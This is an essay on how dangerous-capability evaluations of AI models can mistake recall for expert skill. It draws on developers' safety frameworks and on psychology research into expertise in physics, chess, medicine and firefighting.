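# Telling recall from expert problem solving in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

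## What goes wrong when recall is taken for skill?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could contribute to serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Most of the models tested are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. They write text in response to requests and can also run programs and operate other software. The companies that build these models test them before release. Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent organisations also test them.

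The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes three common methods of testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators can give to many models and usually mark by computer. In a red-team exercise, people act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model in open-ended conversation. In a controlled study, one group works on a task with the model, another works on it with the internet or other existing tools, and researchers compare how far each group gets. Controlled studies are slow and expensive, whereas benchmarks are quick, and many consist of questions with a known right answer.

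Such questions can reward recall, which means producing or recognising a stored fact on request. Causing serious harm would also require a person or machine to do the work. Expert performance means reliably superior results on the tasks that make up the real work of a field. Operational skill is the ability to carry a real task through to a working result, despite errors and surprises. A person can have operational skill without being an expert, and that lower standard may be what matters for a test of danger.

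### From a test result to a decision

Test results matter because developers have tied decisions to them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or limit release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the published policies of twelve developers, and under most of those policies, developers compare evaluation results with capability thresholds. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes the principle as an if-then commitment, under which the company must bring in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability.

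Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), each model that the policy covers goes through automated tests before release. For each test, the company has set in advance a level of performance that signals a possible problem. Staff report the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as probing by human experts or a laboratory study. The group then recommends what to do, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. Safeguards must be in place before release if a model reaches the threshold OpenAI calls High, and also during development if it reaches the one called Critical.

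The company's Astra model went through this process in 2026. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in computer security, and it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September 1, after more tests, it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It had by then delayed parts of the development and release, and it planned to open the most advanced security functions to a small group of testers first. Two days later it released the model with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI paused the work in August because its tests had left the question open, and developers had acted on such doubts before. The *International AI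 Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that further testing would put a new model over a threshold.

### A car that will not start

Recall and skill can be very different. Suppose a car will not start. The question "What voltage does a healthy car battery show when the engine is off?" tests recall. A person who has never opened a bonnet can learn the answer, about 12.6 volts, in a minute.

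The next example is a diagnosis question. A driver turns the key and hears a single loud click, but the engine does not turn over. The headlights stay bright while she holds the key. The battery is a month old. What should she check next?

When a car clicks but won't start and its lights stay bright, someone working from stored facts may well blame the battery, because a flat battery is a very common reason for a car not to start. That is probably wrong here, since with a flat battery the lights would have dimmed as soon as the starter tried to draw current. A mechanic considers the click and the bright lights together and suspects the starter motor, or the switch and cables that feed it. The mechanic then measures whether voltage reaches the motor while somebody turns the key. If it does and the motor stays still, the motor has failed, and if it doesn't, the fault is somewhere before the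 motor.

None of the facts in this reasoning is obscure, but it is hard to see which ones apply to this particular car. Still, a question's form does not determine whether it tests recall or problem solving. A trainee who has read "one click, bright lights: suspect the starter" in a troubleshooting chart can answer the diagnosis question by recall, and a language model's training text may contain many such charts. Conversely, a mechanic who has forgotten the figure of 12.6 volts can still get the car going.

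Even after a correct diagnosis, someone still has to repair the car, and the motor may be hard to reach behind rusted bolts. An experienced mechanic can feel through the spanner that a bolt is about to shear, but would struggle to describe that feeling in written instructions. This is tacit knowledge: know-how that a person has not put, or cannot put, into words. Developers already try to test for some of it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for instance, groups formal knowledge of biology with the tacit knowledge that matters for laboratory work. People disagree about how much tacit knowledge a written test can measure.

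### From a right answer to a raised risk

Evaluators often go from a test score to a warning about harm without listing the steps in between. They assume that correct answers show knowledge of the field, that this knowledge is enough to solve the field's problems, and that a model that can solve them can also carry out the work or guide a person who does. They then conclude that this ability makes harm more likely.

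Psychologists and educational testers have long studied how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures, which they call construct validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the idea to machine learning. They compare a benchmark to an intelligence test, whose puzzles matter only for what people infer from them, and write the inference as M ∧ A → I: a measurement M, together with assumptions A, supports a conclusion I. Without the assumptions, the conclusion does not follow. Consistent results are not enough, because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of the ability in question (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adopts the view that validity belongs to a particular claim about a score. On this view, the same questions can be good evidence that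 a model will answer similar questions but poor evidence that it can do a job.

Even the modest inference from correct answers to knowledge of the field needs support. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for generalising from a score to unseen questions: the test questions are independent of the model, they are a random sample from one population of questions, and there are enough of them. The inference can fail if the model was trained on the questions and their answers, if the questions cover only a small part of the field, or if a multiple-choice format lets the model eliminate the wrong options without knowing the right one. Even when all three conditions hold, they justify only a claim about further questions of the same kind.

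Knowing a field doesn't guarantee that a model can solve the field's problems. Reynolds draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why the two are hard to tell apart. Every emerald examined so far is green. That record fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that emeralds are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The hypotheses predict different colours only for emeralds examined from that date on. In the same way, a run of right answers about cars fits both "can diagnose cars" and "recognises questions from familiar sources", and more questions from the same sources may never separate the two. Separating them requires a case where they predict different results.

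The person who writes the question can also do part of the solver's work. In my example, the driver's question mentioned the click, the headlights and the age of the battery.

 A real driver may only say that the car is dead, and finding out which details matter is then part of the problem.

Evaluators often compare the model's score with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same test. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists appropriate baselines among the requirements for a sound assessment. A baseline helps evaluators interpret a score, but it doesn't change what the test measures. If the questions call for recall, a model that beats the specialists has shown that it remembers more than they do. Specialists can be skilled without memorizing such details, as mechanics are when they look up tightening torques.

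A model that can solve written problems may still be unable to carry out the work or guide a person who does. A written problem has tidy facts and ends with the answer, while in real work the first attempt often fails for reasons that nobody wrote down. Guidance also depends on the person being guided, who has to notice the right thing, describe it accurately and have the manual skill to act on the advice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its model, states that the scores on one set of biology questions do not establish whether the model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's experimental performance. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), the main barrier for an untrained person in a biology laboratory is often skill, not knowledge.

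This step is weaker in some fields than in others. In computer security, the work happens in software, so an agent (an AI model that acts in steps with tools) can attempt the whole job on its own. An evaluator can then watch it do the task, or something close to it, and has less need to infer the skill from answers.

**"It can do or guide the work, so harm becomes more likely."** Whether harm becomes more likely depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. If a repair video would have helped the driver just as much, even a very capable model gives her no uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based uplift, such as a better written plan, from what they call real uplift, in which an untrained person becomes able to do a complex technical task competently.

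Even real uplift may leave an attacker short of the goal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the expertise, money, materials, equipment and access that the actor can use to reach it. A model may add some rungs and leave others missing, so the same model can make little difference to a novice who lacks most of the ladder and a large difference to a trained group that lacks a single rung. On this account, a skill is dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm.

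Doubts about the steps compound. Suppose an evaluator gives each of the four steps an 80% chance of holding if the steps before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

Strong evidence for every step might still not be enough, because the pieces of evidence have to fit together. *BioTIER* (2026) distinguishes tests of what a model "knows", tests on applied research tasks, and studies of whether people perform better with AI. Different teams usually produce these, using different models, tasks and participants. One team may show that a model solves written problems, and another that people do better at some laboratory task with a product that includes search and other tools. Both results can be sound even if the first doesn't explain or predict the second. Reynolds treats whether the pieces of evidence connect as a separate question from how strong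 each one is.

### Two ways to be wrong

Evaluators who see high marks on difficult-looking questions can conclude that a model could guide a novice through the work, when it has only reproduced what specialists have written. The resulting safeguards burden legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledges that its extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems. False alarms may also make people more likely to ignore a later, justified warning.

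The opposite error is to conclude that a model has only memorised the answers when it also has the skill. If a test's answers appear in a textbook, the model's correct answers are no longer evidence of skill, but they aren't evidence that it lacks the skill either. A person can know the troubleshooting chart by heart and also be a good mechanic. A test can also miss skill if the model refuses to answer or lacks tools that a determined user would give it. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model.

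A model with a dangerous skill can be released if testing misses that skill. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. Google tries to leave a margin by setting "alert thresholds", which should flag a model before it reaches a critical level. This margin helps when a model improves between tests, but it helps less when a test measures the wrong thing, because the alert may depend on the same test. Changing the score that triggers an alert on such a test mostly trades one error for another. A higher score misses more skilled models, while a lower one flags more models that only remember.

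Anthropic has described being at risk of making either of the two errors in biology. Its models pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so the results are no longer strong evidence that the risk is low, but they are not strong evidence that it is high either. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It has applied the safeguards anyway, but concedes that its own uncertainty is a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

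## How do experts see and recognise a problem?

A mechanic who hears one click, notices that the headlights stay bright and thinks of the starter motor has already decided what kind of fault this is. Psychologists call the result a problem representation, meaning the solver's mental picture of what kind of problem this is and what matters in it. Someone with a good representation may need only one or two facts to solve the problem, while someone with a poor one can know all the relevant facts and never use them. Much of the evidence comes from physics, chess, medicine and firefighting, where researchers could give the same case to people with very different amounts of experience.

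### Sorting problems without solving them

How a person represents a problem cannot be observed directly, so Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, inferred it from how people sorted problems into groups. In their first study, the experts were eight advanced doctoral students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person received 24 cards with problems from a standard textbook and grouped the problems they would solve in similar ways. They had no pencil or paper, so they could not work out the answers first.

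The doctoral students made 8.4 groups on average and the undergraduates 8.6, and both sorted the cards into nearly the same groups the second time. But they sorted on a different basis. All eight undergraduates put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven of them paired two problems about blocks on a ramp. Six of the eight doctoral students paired two problems that look quite different but can both be solved using conservation of energy. Chi and colleagues call the objects and terms in a problem its surface structure, and the physical law that solves it its deep structure. The National Academies Press gives an example of shared deep structure in a boat in a river current and an aeroplane in a headwind, which physicists see as problems about relative velocity.

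The doctoral students were also slower than the novices on the first sort, taking about 45 seconds a card compared with 30. Chi and colleagues suggest that the students had to think more deeply about each problem to find its principle.

For a second study, the researchers wrote 20 problems in which surface and deep structure varied separately. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. A novice sorted the problems by the objects in them. He also labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because their wording mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A physics professor's groups matched the researchers' own analysis on all but one problem. A fourth-year physics student came in between. He recognised force problems but kept the ones with springs apart from the ones with ramps. The evidence is suggestive but limited,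 since Chi and colleagues describe how only four people sorted the problems.

The third study bears most directly on the difference between recall and skill. Two experts and two novices had three minutes to say everything they knew about a type of problem, such as problems with inclined planes. One novice knew a lot about the angle of the plane, the mass and height of the block, and the coefficients of friction, but he mentioned conservation of energy only at the end and didn't present it as a method. One expert began with the laws she might use and the conditions under which each applies, then described the planes and blocks. Chi and colleagues rewrote the transcripts as if-then rules. A typical expert rule was to use conservation of mechanical energy if the plane is smooth. The novices' rules mostly led to a quantity to look for, such as the mass of the block, and some had a condition but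 no action. The novice would probably have done well on a quiz about inclined planes, but although he knew that it mattered whether the block was at rest, he didn't know what to do about it.

In the last study, two physicists who had often taught mechanics and two novices with an A in the subject thought aloud about how they would approach the 20 problems. The physicists named a principle almost every time and nearly always agreed with each other. One of them had her first candidate after reading, on average, a fifth of the problem. The novices either described general habits, such as thinking of formulas and relating them to each other, or started on the equations. When the researchers asked which features had guided them, the novices named words in the problem, such as "friction". The physicists named things they had to infer, such as that the situation had a before and an after, or that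 no outside force acted. Yet when other novices and graduate students circled the words that affected how hard a problem was, both groups circled largely the same ones, so the experts were inferring more from the same words.

One problem from this study is worth working through. A block of mass M falls from a height h onto a spring of stiffness k, and the solver has to find the greatest compression of the spring, s. An expert compared the energy at the top with the energy at the bottom, which leads to

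Mg(h + s) = ½ks²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A novice thought of gravity, which gave him the force Mg, then of the spring, which gave him the force ks, and set the two equal. Both formulas are correct. But Mg = ks describes the block sitting still on the spring after all the bouncing has stopped, and the height of the fall has dropped out of the equation altogether. For a block of one kilogram that falls one metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the novice's equation gives a compression of about 1 centimetre. The expert's gives about 15. The novice had recalled two true facts, and his picture of the problem contained a weight and a spring but no beginning and end.

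### Forward from the givens, backward from the goal

Experts and novices also differ in where they start. Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980) reported in *Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems* that experts work forward from the quantities a problem gives, while novices work backward from the quantity it asks for. Hambrick (1998), summarising their article, uses the example of a block sliding down a ramp. The problem gives the ramp's length, its angle and the friction, and asks for the block's speed at the bottom.

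An expert uses the angle and the friction to calculate the acceleration, a. She then uses a and the length l to calculate the speed, v = √(2al). A novice begins with v and looks for a formula that contains it. He finds v² = 2al, notices that he doesn't have a, looks for a formula for a that he can fill in, and puts the result into the first formula. Both get the right answer from the same two formulas.

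Knowing more formulas cannot be what separates experts from novices. *Expertise in Problem Solving* (Chi, Glaser and Rees, 1981) illustrates this with two computer models by Simon and Simon (1978), one imitating an expert and the other a novice as each worked through problems about motion in a straight line. The models contained basically the same equations but selected the next one differently. This difference was enough to reproduce the two people's choices quite closely, although the human expert had been about four times as fast as the novice. The more elaborate models that Larkin, McDermott and colleagues built a little later, in *Models of competence in solving physics problems* (1980), differ in how they select principles and how automatically they apply them.

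Beginners work backward from the goal because working forward is risky unless you already know that the calculation will lead somewhere. Experts know this because they have solved many such problems. Another of Larkin's programs started out working backward. Each time it succeeded, it stored a new rule that would produce the same quantity directly whenever the inputs were known, so with practice it came to work forward. *Situational Knowledge in Physics* (Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler, 2002) likewise describes experts who can use the features of a problem at a glance.

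Experts don't always work forward, though. Chi, Glaser and Rees note that they go back to planning carefully from the goal when problems get harder. Working forward is therefore a sign that the problem is familiar. A tester who sees a quick, direct solution has learned that the solver has a routine for this kind of problem, but still has to find out how it handles problems for which it has no routine.

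### When others repeated the sorting

The sorting study had been cited more than 3,000 times by 2012, but it has been hard to replicate. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, informally asked physics education researchers about replication attempts and concluded that most fail and that the failures go unpublished.

In one published attempt, in 1990, Henry Veldhuis compared 94 introductory students and five more advanced ones with 20 professors. Two of his four sets of cards contained ordinary textbook problems, and one of these imitated the original set as closely as he could manage. He could draw no conclusion from either. In the other two sets, every problem had exactly one surface feature and one physical principle. The professors sorted these cards by principle, while the students did something more complicated than sorting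 by objects.

Wolf and colleagues had 18 physics professors and 23 students sort 50 problems into groups. They found no significant difference between professors and students in the number of groups, the size of the largest group or several other overall measures. They then measured, card by card, how far any two people disagreed about which problems belong together. The largest source of variation was unrelated to physics. Some people, whom they call stackers, made a few big piles and often put one problem in several of them, while others, the spreaders, made many small piles. Wolf and colleagues remark that card sorting may reflect the state of someone's office more than their expertise in physics. Professors and students differed only on the second-largest source of variation.

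Wolf's (2012) dissertation, *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, recalculated the result from the same data for some 315,000 smaller sets of five or ten cards. Some sets separated professors and students almost completely, and others hardly at all. The best sets drew on many chapters of the textbook, called for different kinds of procedure and contained easy problems. When a problem is so hard that nobody can tell what it is about, professors and students alike sort it more or less at random. This isn't quite the same as running the experiment 315,000 times, because people might sort ten cards differently if they had never seen the other forty. Still, a researcher could evidently choose cards that show a large gap between experts and novices or almost none, and someone choosing questions for a test could presumably do the same.

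Mason and Singh (2011), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, raise a different doubt, about who counts as an expert. The experts in the original study were graduate students. Mason and Singh had about 400 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors sort 25 problems into groups, and rated each group as good, moderate or poor. Good groups were based on a physical principle. The graduate students' results overlapped widely with those of the 180 introductory students whose course used calculus, and were closer to theirs than to the professors'.

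The beginners did better than the original novices. Mason and Singh gave the seven surviving original problems to a class of 109 students, of whom 31% used energy principles as a category and 19% used ramps. In 1981, none of the eight novices had used energy principles and half had used ramps. Eight volunteers are a very small sample, though, and physics teaching may have changed since, perhaps partly because of the 1981 study.

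Interviews showed another weakness of the method. Some students who made a pile called "friction" knew that Newton's second law would solve the problems in it, but chose the narrower label because "force" seemed vague to them. Several professors sorted a problem under the wrong principle and corrected themselves when Mason and Singh asked how they would solve it.

The original claim holds up only in part. Professors, who have a great deal of experience, sort by principle more often than anyone else, and a well-chosen set of cards can reveal this. The sharp division between two types of people has not held up. Sorting problems is also only a proxy for solving them, for AI models as well as people.

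### Chess positions and chunks

The study of expertise began with chess, where players seem to see what matters on a board within seconds. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, had players of different strengths think aloud while they chose a move. According to Chi, Glaser and Rees, masters and weaker players considered about as many moves, looked no more than five moves ahead and searched in the same way. De Groot then showed players a position for a few seconds and had them rebuild it from memory. Masters could reproduce it almost perfectly, but weaker players could not.

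In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon tested a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, the master put about 16 pieces in the right place from memory, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. The master did no better than the others when the pieces were arranged at random, so he couldn't simply have had a better memory.

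Their explanation, chunk theory, starts from the fact that everyone, master or beginner, can hold only a handful of items in short-term memory. With practice, a player stores recurring configurations, such as a castled king behind its pawns, in long-term memory as single units called chunks. When the player looks at a new board, each familiar configuration calls up its chunk, and short-term memory needs to hold only a pointer to it. To rebuild the board, the player unpacks the pointers one by one. A master and a beginner may both be holding five items, but each of the master's items contains several pieces.

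Chase and Simon tested this by watching players rebuild the board from memory. Players placed pieces in bursts, and the researchers treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between chunks. In a second version, the players copied a board that stayed in view, and each glance back at it marked a new chunk. The master's chunks contained three to six pieces, while the beginner's contained only one. Chi, Glaser and Rees report that the two remembered about the same number of chunks.

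Chunks also explain how a master can find a good move so fast. If a stored pattern comes with moves that usually work, recognising the pattern brings a move to mind before any search begins, and the player searches only to check it. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. The mechanic's click and bright headlights would be a chunk of the same kind. When skilled electronics technicians redraw a circuit diagram from memory, they group parts by function, such as the parts of an amplifier or a filter, while beginners group parts that are near each other on the page.

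In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed the experiments that had used random positions and found that stronger players usually remembered them somewhat better than weaker players did. Textbooks had overstated the original result by reporting that masters had no advantage at all on random boards. The advantage is much smaller than with real positions, and the original study, which had three players, could easily have missed it. The correction fits chunk theory rather well, because even a random board will contain a few small familiar patterns by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will find more of them.

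Other findings fitted chunk theory less well. A second task straight after seeing a board does little damage to a player's memory of it. Chunk theory implies that the task should wipe out much of that memory, because the board is still held in short-term memory. Masters can also remember several boards shown one after another, which should need far more chunks than short-term memory can hold. Gobet and Simon therefore added templates to the theory. A template grows out of a chunk that a player meets very often, such as the typical arrangement after a particular opening. It has a fixed core of pieces and slots for the things that vary, such as where a certain knight stands. Learning a new chunk takes several seconds, whereas filling a slot takes a fraction of a second. A master who recognises the opening therefore already knows where most of the pieces are and only has to fill in the few details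 particular to this game. The result is held in long-term memory, where a second task does little damage.

A template resembles what the physicists had when they recognised an energy problem, a ready-made structure that also indicates what to look for next. But rebuilding a board is still a memory task. In 1981 Chi, Glaser and Rees pointed out that no one had yet explicitly connected the chunks experts remember to the complex skill they perform. Better chess players also remember more, which makes it easy to assume that memory and skill go together.

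### When students remember more than doctors

In medicine, psychologists who gave clinical cases to students and doctors found that advanced students often remember more of a case than experienced physicians do, although the physicians are better at diagnosing it. Recall rises with level of training and then falls, a pattern that Schmidt, Boshuizen and Hobus (1988) were already calling the "intermediate effect" in *Transitory Stages In the Development of Medical Expertise*.

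In the best-known demonstration, Schmidt and Boshuizen's *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall* (1993), people at different levels of medical training studied a case and then wrote down what they remembered. Those at intermediate levels remembered more than both the beginners and the experts. The effect disappeared when the researchers shortened the study time.

In a dentistry study by Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009), diagnoses became more accurate with experience, but fifth-year students wrote down more of the case than third-year students, fourth-year students or experts. In *Expert-Novice Differences in Memory*, students, hospital residents and internists (specialists in internal medicine) also took a test with cues and a test in which they only had to recognise details. The students consistently beat the internists, a result that cannot be explained by experts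 not bothering to write everything down.

Schmidt and Boshuizen explain the effect by how medical knowledge changes with use. *Expertise in clinical pathology* lays out their theory in three stages. Students first build networks of biomedical concepts that connect causes to symptoms in many small steps. As they diagnose patients, they follow the same chains repeatedly and begin to skip the intermediate steps, until a whole chain is condensed into one higher-level concept, a process called encapsulation. Finally, they form illness scripts, which combine the circumstances that make a disease likely, the fault in the body and its consequences.

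Suppose a patient has swollen ankles, a bulging neck vein and trouble breathing when lying flat. A student may work out how a weak heart could produce each sign. An experienced physician recognises heart failure without doing this. Ten minutes later, the student can list all three signs because of that work, while the physician mainly remembers a patient with heart failure. Schmidt (2007), in *How expertise develops in medicine*, writes that students' detailed processing is laborious and prone to error, and that it leads them to remember more if they have enough time. That would also explain why their advantage in recall vanished under time pressure.

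In their second experiment, Schmidt and Boshuizen tested the explanation by activating relevant knowledge in advance, and produced an intermediate effect. Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, found that the share of encapsulating concepts in what people recalled rose with expertise, even when physicians read cases from outside their own specialty. In another article, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) argue that the older layers of detailed knowledge stay available for cases that the newer ones cannot handle.

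The evidence is mixed. *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (1998) repeated most of the 1993 study with second-, fourth- and sixth-year students and internists, using four cases and allowing between 30 seconds and three minutes for each. Diagnostic accuracy rose with expertise as expected, but the intermediate effect did not appear. Memory for laboratory data is another exception. According to *Using cognitive theory to facilitate medical education*, experts in one study remembered numerical laboratory data better than students, but the difference was no longer reliable when people knew beforehand that their memory would be tested.

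How the researcher sets the task seems to matter a good deal. In *Inducing expertise effects in clinical case recall*, Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues (2005) gave some participants instructions that led them to analyse a case in more detail. This changed how much the experts recalled, but not how much anyone else did. When the laboratory data came as part of a full patient history, the intermediate effect returned. Wimmers and colleagues conclude that experts recall more than others only when something disrupts their normal way of reading a case. In *'Tell me what you know'*, students typed everything they knew about a disease, and the number of encapsulated ideas did not grow over the years of training. This may be because the question named a disease but presented no patient, and so did not call up knowledge that people form by seeing patients.

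I put little weight on the exact shape of the curve, which depends on time, material and instructions. The separation between recall and diagnosis is better supported, because diagnostic accuracy rose with expertise even in the study where the intermediate effect did not appear. Recall here means memory for a case that someone has just read, so the finding doesn't imply that students would beat physicians in an exam on textbook knowledge. But an evaluator who scored people or AI models by how many details of a case they recalled might rank a fifth-year student above the specialist who gets the diagnosis right.

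### Deciding without comparing options

Physicians can take their time over a written case. To learn how people decide under time pressure, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fireground commanders, the officers who direct the work at a fire, in the 1980s. They went through difficult incidents in detail and identified 156 decision points. At about 80% of these, the commanders recognised the situation and knew what to do without comparing options. Klein had expected them to weigh at least two.

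In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, a commander sees a situation as an instance of a familiar type. He then knows which cues to watch, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what one normally does. He imagines carrying out the usual action, and if it works in his imagination, he does it. If he foresees a difficulty, he adjusts the plan, and he moves on to the next option only if he can't fix it. He takes the first plan that will work without looking for the best one.

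In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what looked like a simple kitchen fire. They sprayed water on it, but the fire didn't react as it should have. The living room was also hotter than a small fire would make it, and strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and shortly afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The fire had been in the basement underneath them. The lieutenant had noticed that the fire didn't match his expectations for a kitchen fire, even though he never suspected there was a basement.

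The model has much in common with chunk theory, and Klein drew on Simon's work. In both, experts first recognise a situation and then deliberately check what that recognition suggests. But the evidence for Klein's model is weaker than the evidence from chess. Klein relied on what commanders remembered of their own decisions, sometimes long after the event, and people can be wrong about how they reached a decision. His interviews also concentrated on commanders with a good reputation, and could not show how often the same kind of intuition misleads people.

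### When is recognition worth trusting?

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on that question. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure of his judgements. He stayed just as sure of new ones after reports from the officer school showed that his earlier judgements had predicted almost nothing. He and Klein expected to disagree about intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009) they agreed on two conditions that must hold before anyone should trust an expert's intuition.

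First, the environment must be regular enough that the cues a person can observe have a stable connection with what happens next. That connection can be probabilistic. Poker involves a lot of luck, but some ways of playing a hand are reliably better than others, and a player can learn them. Second, the person must have had a chance to learn these regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and chess meet both conditions fairly well. Long-term political forecasting fails the first because the events depend on too much that nobody can observe. The second can fail even where the first holds. An anaesthetist finds out within minutes whether a decision was right, whereas a radiologist may never hear what happened to the patient.

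Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician with a great reputation for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. Every correct prediction strengthened his confidence in his method.

Confidence, years of experience and the respect of colleagues are therefore poor evidence of skill. This matters a lot for an expert baseline, because evaluators usually recruit specialists by their degrees and job titles. If those specialists have never had good feedback on the kind of judgement the test requires, their score may be a low standard to compare against.

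Kahneman and Klein add that expertise is often uneven. A professional can have excellent intuitions about one part of the job, where feedback is good, and worthless ones about another. An auditor may be skilled with figures but no better than anyone else at spotting fraud. People often don't know where their skill ends, and a case beyond it can feel just as familiar as the ones they have learned from.

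## What do experts do when a case is new?

Recognition helps with cases that resemble earlier ones. A case is novel when the solver's stored patterns and procedures do not fit it. Faced with such a case, one expert may keep applying the usual procedure, while another who does equally well on ordinary cases changes it or invents a new one. Psychologists call this ability to adapt or invent procedures adaptive expertise.

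### The greenhouse and the field

In *Two Courses of Expertise* (1984; book chapter 1986), Hatano and Inagaki explain the difference by comparing two people who grow plants. An amateur gardener has raised African violets many times in a greenhouse that controls temperature and humidity automatically. He follows the instructions and gets good flowers, but he doesn't know which conditions the plants like or what the fertiliser contains. A farmer has grown rice or corn through years of changeable weather and has learned how the crop responds.

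Hatano and Inagaki call the gardener a routine expert, someone who is fast and accurate as long as their materials and conditions stay the same. If the greenhouse heating failed, the gardener could do little more than try things and see what happened. The farmer is an adaptive expert, who can probably cope with an odd season or a plant disease and advise less experienced neighbours.

The farmer also has some knowledge of why the procedure works. A person with this knowledge may be able to explain the principle. Someone who can't explain it may still be able to judge which variations of the procedure would work, or adapt it when conditions change. For a tester, these abilities are probably better signs of the knowledge than an explanation, because people can memorize an explanation.

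Routine expertise comes from repetition under stable conditions and can reach a very high level. Hatano and his colleagues studied Japanese abacus experts who calculate on an imagined abacus. The best could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, but their memory for letters or the names of fruit was ordinary. In another study, third-graders who took abacus lessons after school became faster and more accurate at written addition and subtraction, but they understood carrying and borrowing no better than before.

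To become adaptive, a person has to see what happens when the procedure varies, and needs at least a rough model of what they are working on to know which variations to look at. Hatano and Inagaki describe a five-year-old who had grown flowers and compared hers with her friends'. She concluded that flowers are like people, who go hungry without food and fall ill if they eat too much. Her model was inaccurate, but she could still use it to tell that too much fertiliser would harm a plant.

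Hatano and Inagaki suggest that people experiment more when their materials already vary, when little depends on the result, and when those around them ask why a method works. In one of their experiments, students translated an English letter into Japanese. Those who expected to be evaluated spent longer and looked up more words, but did less with the expressions that called for inference. This supports Hatano and Inagaki's account of the causes only indirectly, and they call that account speculation.

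Their account adds variation to Kahneman and Klein's condition that the environment be regular, because people may learn only one way of doing things if their environment never varies. Farming has both, because crops respond to drought in much the same way every time but droughts come unpredictably.

### A good move that hides a better one

Stored patterns can do harm even when nothing about the task has changed. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out quantities of water with jugs of fixed sizes. One of his problems, which Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, retell, offers jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units and asks for 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice:

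127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins set five problems that could all be solved by the same long method, then two that also had a much shorter solution. More than 80% of people missed the shorter solution. He then set a problem that only the short method could solve. Of the people who had practised the long method, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not.

Luchins's volunteers had practised on only five problems, which did not make them experts. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, tested whether real expertise has the same effect. They gave 34 strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence that every serious player knows. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud as they searched.

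All the players noticed the smothered mate first, then looked for a shorter win. The six Grandmasters found the three-move win, as did three of the six International Masters and two of the 11 Masters. None of the 11 Candidate Masters found it, though even they, the lowest group, were far stronger than the average club player. Bilalić and colleagues then moved one bishop, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the three-move win. Every player who had missed the shorter win now found it, so they had the skill to find it in the first position.

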